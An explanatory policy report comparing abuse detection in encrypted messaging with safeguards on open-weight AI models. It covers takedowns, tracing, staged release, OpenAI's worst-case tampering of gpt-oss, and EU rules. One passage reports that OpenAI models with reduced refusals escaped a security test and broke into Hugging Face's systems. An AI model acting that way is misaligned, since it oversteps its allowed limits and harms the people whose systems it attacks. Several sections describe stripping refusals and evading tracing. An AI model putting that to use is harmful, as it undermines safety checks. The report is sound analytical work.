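For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) asked companies which methods they use and find most useful. She sent her survey between April and June 2021 to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations, and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 of them. Their services ranged from a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about 2 billion.

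All the companies in the survey used both metadata and user reports. For most of the 12 kinds of abuse it covered, they rated user reports the most useful way of finding it. The clear exception was images of child sexual abuse, for which the companies strongly agreed that automatic scanning worked best. They agreed less about grooming and other sexual exploitation of children. Pfefferkorn also found that many reporting tools did not let users report every relevant kind of abuse, which companies could fix without changing their encryption.

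The sample is small, and she recruited partly through personal contacts. The answers are also opinions about usefulness, not measurements of how much abuse each method finds, and a company cannot easily know what all of its methods miss. Still, the result makes sense, because harassment and fraud have victims who want them to stop, while people who trade abuse images do not report each other. Encryption therefore hinders moderators much less with some kinds of abuse than with others, and the debate about it has concentrated on the kind where it hinders them most.

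### The privacy cost of metadata

Metadata can be as revealing as the messages. A record that an official contacted a journalist an hour before a story appeared may identify the source even if nobody can read the conversation. A company that keeps such records to find abusers can lose them to hackers or have to hand them over to a government. Kamara and colleagues suggest analyzing the metadata on the user's phone to reduce this risk, but many patterns of abuse appear only when accounts are compared, which a phone cannot do.

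Services that collect less metadata protect their users better but have less information to act on when somebody abuses the service. This affects even user reports. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) explains that ordinary franking requires the company to know which account sent a message, so it does not suit services such as Signal that let users hide their identities. The paper presents a version that does suit them and preserves some deniability. No comparable design can recover the account patterns, because such services try not to learn them.

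### Removing a model from a website

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a website. The best known is Hugging Face, where developers and hobbyists publish models. The company behind such a site can see the files, the description and the number of downloads, and it can delete the page or require people to identify themselves before downloading. It cannot see what anyone does with the model afterwards.

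A model's description may make its purpose obvious, as a group's name may on WhatsApp. If it does not, someone has to test the model. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, and that testing thousands of models for what they could do after tampering would take a lot of computing. A site with no rules against such models would not try to find or remove them.

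Taking a model down has not reliably made it unavailable. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board known for abuse, but people could still get copies from file-sharing networks. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and another account published a copy on the same site. The second case is weaker evidence about bans, because the model's licence allowed sharing and Hugging Face had not prohibited the model. Neither case shows how many people gave up when they could no longer download the model from its original page.

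Speed matters a great deal when taking down a model's download page. Casper and colleagues report 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, a page that stayed up for one week would allow about 700,000 downloads. Many of those would be repeat or automatic downloads, but one copy is enough for someone to start sharing the model again.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless thinks stopping downloads can slow a model's spread. It also suggests offering a safer replacement so that the withdrawn model becomes obsolete sooner. That should work on ordinary users, who want the better model anyway, but someone who chose the old one because it lacked safeguards has no reason to switch.

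### Tracing modified copies

A hosting site that bans a model also has to recognise it when somebody uploads it again under another name, perhaps after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. A developer can put a watermark in the weights before release, either by training the model to respond unusually to a secret input or by adding a faint numerical pattern to the weights themselves. Alternatively, researchers can compare two models' weights statistically to judge whether one descends from the other, which works even if the developer did nothing to prepare for it.

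Both methods are less reliable after ordinary changes to a model. Fine-tuning a model, compressing it to run on a smaller computer, or averaging its weights with another model's can make some watermarks undetectable. Comparing weights works better for a model with one parent than for a blend of several, and it works poorly for a new model trained to imitate an old one's answers. People who want to hide a model's origin can make it even harder to trace.

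Another obstacle is the number of comparisons. Checking each of 3,000 models against all the others takes about 4.5 million, and a large site may receive thousands of new models a day. Looking for copies of one banned model is much easier because each upload needs only one comparison. The UK AI Security Institute says tracing is like fingerprinting in a criminal investigation, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It expects the main barrier to be getting hosting sites to build the methods into their systems.

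Developers have shown little interest in tracing so far. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in technical reports for the most downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations, or in those for several image and video generators. Better tracing would also help only with published models, because a modified copy kept on a private computer never passes through a site that could check it. Tracing also identifies a model rather than the person using it.

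### What cloud companies can control

Someone without powerful processors can rent them from a cloud company. If the company runs the model for its customers, it has the same powers as the developer of a hosted model. If it only rents out the machines, it knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it does not normally look at what they run. Businesses would object if it did, for the same reasons they want local control of a model.

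Checking cloud customers' identities can deter people who fear getting caught and can help investigators afterwards, but it is less likely to reveal misuse as it happens. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, restoring biology knowledge to a filtered model took about 17 hours on two processors, which would look much like a small business's job to adapt a model. Cloud companies are better placed to notice the very large jobs needed to train a leading model from scratch. Someone running only a small model may not need a cloud company at all.

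### Stopping the harm at a later step

People who get dangerous advice from a model often still need physical materials before they can hurt anyone. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria before shipping it, and many already do. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a filtered model, an unfiltered one or a textbook, so they still work when someone has removed a model's safeguards.

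Screening's weakness is uneven coverage. A buyer may find a company that does not screen, and screening can miss a dangerous sequence that is not on the list or that someone has altered. It also does not stop anyone who already has a dangerous organism. But each company that adopts screening closes off a supplier of dangerous sequences for everyone, and unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the company can update its list the next day.

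Fixing a software flaw similarly protects against attacks that exploit it, no matter which model found it. The software's maintainers can use the same models to look for flaws first. Repairs are especially valuable because computer security may be the hardest subject to filter out of a model. But a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it, many old devices never receive one, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

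Other harms pass through an intermediary later. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, although a scammer who persuades the victim to send cryptocurrency may avoid the bank's checks. The covert influence operation that turned to locally run models still needed thousands of accounts on social networks, which the networks could close.

| Measure | What it can see | Whom it can stop | How people can avoid it |
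|---|---|---|---|
| User reports with franking | Messages that a participant discloses | Senders who reach an unwilling recipient | Deal only with willing people |
| Metadata and profiles | Contacts, timing, group names, pictures | Spammers, scammers and careless offenders | Open new accounts, act less conspicuously |
| Removal by a hosting site | A model's files and description | People who look only on that site | Get a copy elsewhere |
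| Model tracing | The likely origin of a published model | People who re-upload a banned model | Disguise the model or keep it private |
| Cloud company checks | The customer and the amount of computing | Customers who need rented processors and fear identification | Use another company or their own computer |
| DNA screening | The order and the buyer | People who need made-to-order DNA | Find a supplier that does not screen |
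| Software repair | The flaw, but not the attacker | Anyone relying on that flaw | Find another flaw or an unrepaired machine |

Some harms require no later step that a supplier or a bank could block. When offenders privately share an abuse image of a real child, the sharing is itself the harm. Paid live streams are a partial exception, because the payment may leave a trail. When grooming leads to a meeting, parents or police have a last chance to intervene, but they have none when it leads a child to send pictures.

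Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. A person can download one, produce the images and keep them on the same computer without involving any company after the download. If the person then sends them through an encrypted app to someone who wants them, neither is likely to report it, and new images will not be on any list of known material. In these cases, any protection has to come from the app, the model or ordinary police work.

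## What tests and rules apply before weights are published?

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can retrain the model, restrict access or cancel the release, but none of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

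A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a developer can do little about someone who ignores it on a private computer. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

If researchers find a better way to retrain models in 2027, people can also apply it to weights published in 2025. Before release, testers therefore have to estimate what other people could turn the model into, as well as what it can do now.

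### Releasing a model in stages

Casper and colleagues describe steps between private testing and a public download that let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. A cautious release might go through four stages.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing by staff and invited experts | What the model can do with and without its safeguards | Retrain the model or cancel the release |
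| Hosted access, first for a few users and then for more | How people use it and which requests get past its refusals | Block requests, close accounts, replace the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people try to turn the model into | Stop the service and delete the altered versions |
| Public download | Download counts, published copies, reports from users | Publish a new version |

The third stage most closely resembles an open release, because customers can change the model, although it stays on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues expect a developer would normally let customers fine-tune on any data at this stage, to see realistic misuse. That should reveal common abuses and accidental damage to safeguards, but it is less likely to reveal a serious attacker, who has no reason to experiment under observation if the weights will be free to download a few months later.

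Some researchers have looked for options between hosting a model and releasing it for download. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The two must exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which makes it slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares users' inputs for it. According to Casper and colleagues, existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than 100 billion.

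Developers have published little about staged release or tests of tampering. None of the ten widely downloaded 2025 language models that Casper and colleagues examined had documentation that mentioned staged release. Only OpenAI reported testing what tampering could do to its model, gpt-oss.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses, which measures only the version they release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to publish it.

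The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much better equipped than those in most of the tampering tests described earlier. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers to the tasks it attempts. They first rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability.

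OpenAI then trained gpt-oss separately for two kinds of harm. For biology, it trained the model on specialist questions with a web browser. For computer security, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a test system to find hidden text. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but it left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

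The team compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese companies and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after this retraining, it was probably below "High" too.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

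Retraining made much less difference in computer security. Scores on professional-level challenges rose, but by too little to rule out chance, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers had not retrained the rival models as they had gpt-oss. The same retraining would probably have raised the rivals' scores, making gpt-oss's addition smaller than it appeared. OpenAI was judging its own product, although it worked with outside evaluators and published enough detail for others to criticise the tests.

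### What the test could have missed

The team acknowledged that its training data was small and did not cover all the necessary skills. It also did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might try to.

A bigger uncertainty is how much more the same weights could do with better tools. The team gave the model only a basic browser or command line, and cited research in which more elaborate software improved results by tracking progress and dividing work among several agents. Many of the security failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up too early. It looks like better software could partly correct these weaknesses without changing the model. The 2025 scores may therefore underestimate what somebody could do with gpt-oss in later years.

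The model can also solve more challenges when given more attempts. The team extended the trend in its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but they would probably expose an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a company's live network.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide how much risk builds up over successive releases. Suppose every new open-weight model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one before it. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet ten releases would raise the highest available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the total risk as well as the increase from each model. Their use of OpenAI's "High" level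 does that, but only for the harms OpenAI thought to measure.

### What the EU exempts, and what it does not

In most of the world, developers decide how thoroughly to test a model before publishing it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. The European Union's AI Act has gone furthest towards setting rules.

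Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the current legal text, developers of general-purpose models have four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators.
2. Give information to companies that build products with the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The copyright and training-data duties apply whether or not a model qualifies.

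The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to the most capable models and to harms that could spread widely through society. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the text. Recital 104, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, explains that open developers get relief from transparency duties, but that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model that presents systemic risk. That makes sense, because publishing a model lets outsiders inspect it but does not make it less capable of harm.

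A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of calculations is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. By this rule, the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations, less than one four-hundredth of the threshold.

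The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before any testing, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A developer can get a much more capable model from the same amount of computing by distilling a stronger one. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold.

### What the Code of Practice adds for public weights

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detailed guidance. It is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another way. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

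The Code's most important passage for open weights covers how strong safeguards must be. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how they will distribute the model. Refusals that are adequate on a hosted service may therefore be inadequate in a downloadable model. The tampering tests suggest that a developer could not rely on refusals alone if the underlying model were dangerous. It would need evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability even after retraining, or would have to keep the weights private, at least at first. The Code lists delaying the download as an example of a safeguard.

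Signatories must also leave a safety margin for tests that understate a model's ability, later improvements in ability, and safeguards that people get around. These are the main uncertainties in the gpt-oss study. Before release, companies must send the EU's AI Office a report comparing the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not proceed. Their options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, although a recall would not reach downloaded weights.

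After release, signatories must watch for misuse, for example by collecting user feedback and monitoring public forums and software repositories. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

The Code's duty to protect weights from theft ends when a developer publishes them. It also does not apply to a private model that is less capable than some model already available for download. Guarding the weaker model has little point when thieves can download a better one, but this exemption means one company's release can lower the security required of many others.

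### The argument over open weights in July 2026

The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of leading American ones, turned these questions into a public dispute. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, a group of companies defended such models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed it over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

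The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Outside researchers can also find weaknesses in an open model that its developer missed. The research in earlier sections supports this last point, since nearly all the tampering experiments used open weights. However, most of those models were small, so the experiments do not show that researchers need the weights of the most dangerous models.

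Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) gives a good example of how model restrictions can hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models with reduced refusals escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attacking models were closed, and Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the security work they needed to do. A local open-weight model would not have imposed those restrictions. A company could also solve the problem by giving approved defenders fuller access to a hosted model, and the law firm prefers graduated access with accountability.

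Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. In his full statement, published by Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He instead proposes tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

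Amodei disagrees most clearly with the letter on whether wide access helps defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Defenders may do better in computer security, where they can sometimes find and repair a flaw within days. This difference is a good reason to test for particular dangers instead of assuming that openness always helps one side. Amodei also accepts that tests might show that some open models are safe enough.

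Such tests would have little effect if a company could publish a model that failed one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. A government with that power could prohibit the release of a particular open model without banning open models in general. The signatories want to avoid premature restrictions and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is workable for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it when harm appears, but harm from published weights would be demonstrated only after it was too late to prevent their release.

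Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics say it would benefit from more regulation of open ones. The signatories include Nvidia, which would lose sales under stricter chip controls, and many companies that benefit from cheap models. Anthropic has suggested exempting small developers from its proposed rules. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Most academics and start-ups would be exempt, but a company below both financial limits could publish a dangerous model without testing it.

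A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had proposed a middle course of releasing models in tiers, with wider access as the evidence of safety improves. A model too risky for download might then still be available under restrictions. This fits the evidence better than a single rule for all open models, since a small translation model and a leading general-purpose one pose very different risks. Somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough, and governments and companies have not agreed on that. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

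### How much time does a delay buy?

If a company withholds its weights, other companies may soon publish an equally capable model. The time gained is therefore the shorter of the company's own delay and the wait for an equivalent open model. If rivals are six months behind, delaying release by two years gains only six months.

Estimates of the gap vary with what researchers measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI that put open models 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues use a range of 6 to 12 months, in line with the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of under a year. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that distillation could bring China's best models, many of them open, within a few months of America's. Anthropic is a competitor and published no measurement to support its estimate, but Kimi K3 also suggests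 a short gap. None of these figures is specifically about dangerous abilities, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

Delaying the release of gpt-oss would probably have achieved very little, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model scored about as well as the version OpenAI released. A delay matters more for a model well ahead of every open one. A rule that applied to all developers could gain more time than any company acting alone, because it would also slow the company's rivals. If only a few countries adopted the rule, developers elsewhere would determine how soon such models became available.

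Mishcon de Reya says keeping weights closed can delay the spread of capabilities but will not change the long-term outcome, because determined states can build or steal models. The firm recommends designing computer systems assuming that attackers have powerful AI. A few months' delay could be enough to fix important software flaws or add dangerous sequences to DNA-screening lists. But Amodei expects preparing for an engineered pandemic to take years, even in the best case.

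## How far are the two problems alike?

A client-side scanner and a safeguard built into published weights share a basic weakness because each runs on equipment controlled by the person it has to restrain. That person can study either one for as long as they like, test it in private and change it, and the company that designed it sees none of the attempts. The main studies treat scanning and open weights separately, so this comparison is an inference from their results.

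The description fits some cases better than others. A warning on a child's phone protects the phone's owner, who has little reason to disable it. A messaging company also keeps a role after it encrypts messages, because its servers still carry every message (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*). It can therefore refuse to serve an account or an outdated app. Someone running a downloaded model, by contrast, needs nothing more from its developer.

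A scanner is also separate software, and an app sends messages just as well without it. The filters that some developers publish alongside their weights are similar, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Filtering the training data, by contrast, leaves nothing to switch off, so an attacker has to supply what was removed. The nearest equivalent in messaging would be an app that could not send pictures, which would block harmless photos as well as abuse images.

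| Question | Client-side scanning | Safeguards in published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Passing on certain content | Having a certain ability |
| Whom does it observe? | Everyone who uses the app | Nobody |
| Who bears its errors? | People it wrongly flags, and victims of what it misses | Users who need what it withholds, and victims of what it fails to prevent |
| Can the company update it? | Yes, on every phone that still runs the official app | Only in new versions of the model |
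| Does one defeated copy serve everyone? | Only those who install the altered app | Yes, anyone can download the altered model |

An altered app has limits even for those who install it. If only the sender has one, the recipient's phone may still scan the picture after decrypting it. The company can also change its service so that old altered apps stop working, whereas an altered model works for as long as somebody keeps the file.

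Open weights can also weaken systems that still have an intermediary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users may be able to find flaws in an open-weight model that also exist in similar closed models, where the provider's monitoring makes flaws harder to look for. A scanner on a phone could similarly weaken the scanning on companies' servers if both used the same perceptual hash, because people could test ways to evade it without being observed.

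### Watching people or withholding knowledge

Scanning requires examining private messages, and its mistakes harm particular people. If a parent's photo is wrongly flagged, a stranger may look at it, and the parent may lose an account or have to explain the photo to the police. Data filtering examines only training documents, so it cannot put anybody under suspicion, but it makes the model less useful to everyone who needs the knowledge it removes.

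These harms are hard to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner wrongly exposes 100 of an app's million users, and that a filter makes each of 10,000 biologists spend an hour looking things up elsewhere. The filter affects far more people, but none of them has suffered an injustice. The scanner has also searched the messages of the other 999,900 users, most of whom will never notice. A biologist can often make up for the loss by pasting a research paper into the prompt. Someone whom a scanner wrongly flags can appeal, but even if the appeal succeeds, a reviewer has already seen the picture.

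One disadvantage of filtering is that users may not realise a subject is missing from the model, whereas a person whose account closes knows that something has happened. Developers also often don't publish what they removed.

Governments could extend both training-data filtering and message scanning beyond their original purposes. If a government ordered developers to filter out material about a political massacre as well as dangerous biology, users could not learn about the massacre from the resulting models. That would be censorship, but it would not reveal to the government who had asked about the massacre. A scanner that searched for messages about the massacre could identify the people who sent them. An update could also redirect the scanners already on people's phones, while a new filtering rule would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

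A government therefore needs a much stronger case for compulsory scanning than for data filtering, even if both were equally accurate. Not all AI safeguards share filtering's advantage, because a company that monitors conversations with a hosted model also examines what people say in private.

### Frequent offences and rare disasters

Suppose offenders try to send 1,000 abuse images and a scanner blocks half of them. Blocking those 500 images does some good for the children they show, no matter how many others get through.

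Now suppose that 20 groups want to use a model to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Each has a one in ten chance of succeeding with the model's help and no chance without it. These numbers are invented too. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a safeguard stops half of the groups, the chance is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A safeguard that stops 18 of the 20 reduces it to 19%. But this holds only if each group has to defeat the safeguard itself. If either of the two groups that defeat it publishes its altered model, all 20 can use that model, and the chance returns to 88%.

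Partial protection against disasters can still be valuable. If a single group has a 1% chance of success, a safeguard that stops it half the time halves the risk, just as the scanner halved the number of images. But it is hard to tell whether such a safeguard is working. A company dealing with a frequent offence sees some of its failures and can try something else, but a government might not discover that a safeguard against engineered viruses was too weak until somebody released a virus.

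A safeguard's value also depends on who gets past it. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. If careless or half-hearted people commit much of a frequent offence, a safeguard that stops only them still prevents many offences. For a disaster, the few people who would make the effort to get past the safeguard matter most. Some of them may lack other skills or materials, which is why later checks such as DNA screening are so important.

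Both technologies can be involved in both kinds of harm. Scammers use open-weight models every day, and a group could plan a single deadly attack over an encrypted app. The value of a partial safeguard depends much more on the harm it is meant to prevent than on whether it applies to messaging or models.

### Do the encryption disputes of the 1990s help?

The US government has tried before to restrict software that people could copy freely. In the 1990s it applied export controls to encryption. Opponents of controls on open weights cite the court cases that followed, but Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that those cases do not support their position.

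The best known case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it. The department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that both were speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free expression.

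A federal appeals court agreed about the source code, reasoning that cryptographers use code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

The appeals court limited its opinion to source code, which programmers write and read. It made no ruling on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks weights are much closer to object code. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand by reading, and people mainly use them to make a machine do something.

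Rozenshtein argues that weights do not become speech just because other researchers can learn from them how a model works. He borrows the argument from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, who reasoned that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to show them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

Civil-society groups led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla took the other side in a comment to the US government, warning that export controls on publishing weights would hinder scientific dialogue and that courts might find they implicate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein is persuasive about reading weights but less persuasive about studying them, since researchers learn from published weights by experiment, as nearly all of the work on tampering shows. He considers a similar argument, that weights are a kind of scientific data, and answers that their primary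 use is to run the model. That answer is more convincing for a popular chatbot than for a small model published only so that others can check an experiment.

A court might accept that a release is speech and still restrict it. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that the First Amendment covered source code for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it. However, Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on sharing weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, though he points out that most people use hosted ones. The DVD case and Bernstein's were both about publishing code, and neither decided whether a government can make a company search messages before encrypting them.

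The comparison also has practical limits, which Rozenshtein does not discuss. Encryption can hide a crime, but it can't explain how to commit one, as a capable model might. Snuffle was also simple enough for a student to write. Anyone who understood the idea could write something similar, so controls on his code kept it only from people who couldn't. Very few organisations can train a leading AI model, so a rule that stops one of them from publishing its weights can make a real difference until another publishes an equally good model. Once the weights are public, the comparison with the 1990s is much closer, because a government can no more recall them than it could recall encryption software.

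### Abuse images made with open models

The two problems combine when someone makes child sexual abuse images with a modified open-weight generator and shares them through an encrypted app, because no company can see either step. IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Free Press Journal (2026) put the totals at 6,310 and just over 4,500.

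Those figures cover only still images. Including videos, the 2025 total was 8,029 (Henrys, 2026, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*). All these figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they do not show how many images people make and keep to themselves, or what share of them came from open models.

The model's developer can act only before release, mainly by choosing the training images. Developers widely accept that they should remove abuse images, but this may not be enough. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a model can develop harmful abilities from harmless, filtered data. The question is pressing for image generators because they can combine subjects learned from separate images.

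After a model's release, hosting sites can still remove modified versions, and the messaging company can still act on profiles and group names. Scanning for known images would add little, because someone with an image generator can keep making new ones.

Victims can sometimes report misuse themselves, but only after they learn of it. Report Remove is a service that blocks intimate images from appearing online. Free Press Journal reported that the service had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked or manipulated pictures of them to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

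The UK has made it illegal to adapt a model to create this material or to distribute such a model, and developing one can bring up to five years in prison. The law gives hosting sites a clear reason to remove these models and police a further offence to investigate when they seize a computer, but it does not let any company see what people do on their own computers. Hannah Swirsky of the IWF wants companies to build tools "which cannot be abused this way". That standard is demanding for a hosted generator, and no known method can meet it for published weights, because enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

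### AI services that cannot see prompts

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines a hosted model with some of the privacy of an encrypted messenger. When it launched, heise's article *Confer* could not establish which model the chatbot used and assumed it was an open one. Shopifreaks' *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike will integrate his encrypted AI platform Confer* (2026) later reported that Marlinspike had built the service on open-weight models.

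A messaging company's server only has to pass a message on, but a computer running an AI model has to read the prompt to answer it. Gizmodo's *Signal's Founder Turns His Attention to AI's Privacy Problem* describes how Confer handles this. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and the server decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer whose memory the operator cannot read. The hardware also produces a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that lets the user's device check what software is running there. The server sends the reply back encrypted.

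In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that he would also bring this technology to Meta's AI. Muffett predicted "a safety regulatory meltdown" in the blog post *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*. In May Meta launched Incognito Chat, which uses Meta's own Private Processing system. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that nobody can read the conversations, "not even Meta". In August the launch page still described the feature as rolling out, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*.

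Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the system also hides who is asking. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves only that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. It then sends the request through another company's relay so that Meta does not see the user's IP address. *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports Meta's claim that WhatsApp can see only that an account used the feature.

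A company running such a service keeps much more control over its model than one that publishes the weights. Users cannot change the model, and the company can improve its refusals or replace it for everyone at once. A classifier inside the protected environment can block an answer without revealing anything outside it. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Meta says its AI will refuse harmful or illegal requests.

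But the company no longer learns how people use the model. Its staff cannot investigate a suspicious conversation, notice that many accounts belong to one campaign, or find out which requests get past the refusals. If the system also discards each request after answering it, as Meta says it does, a person could spread repeated attempts over separate chats and leave no record connecting them.

How much this matters depends on whether the model is open or closed. If Confer runs an open model that refuses a request, someone with a powerful enough computer can download the same model and remove the refusals. Confer's safeguards therefore mainly restrain people who lack the skill or hardware to do this. Because Meta can offer closed models that people cannot get elsewhere, its refusals matter more, and so does its inability to see when they fail.

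Barczentewicz (2026), in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, thinks Meta was right to give up human review. If a classifier could send flagged conversations to reviewers, users would not know in advance which of their words might leave the protected environment, and hackers or courts could obtain the words that left. The dispute over client-side scanning is essentially the same, since there too software would read a private conversation and report part of it to a company. One practical difference is that the classifier would run on the company's hardware, so users could not remove it, though they could still try to word their requests to avoid detection.

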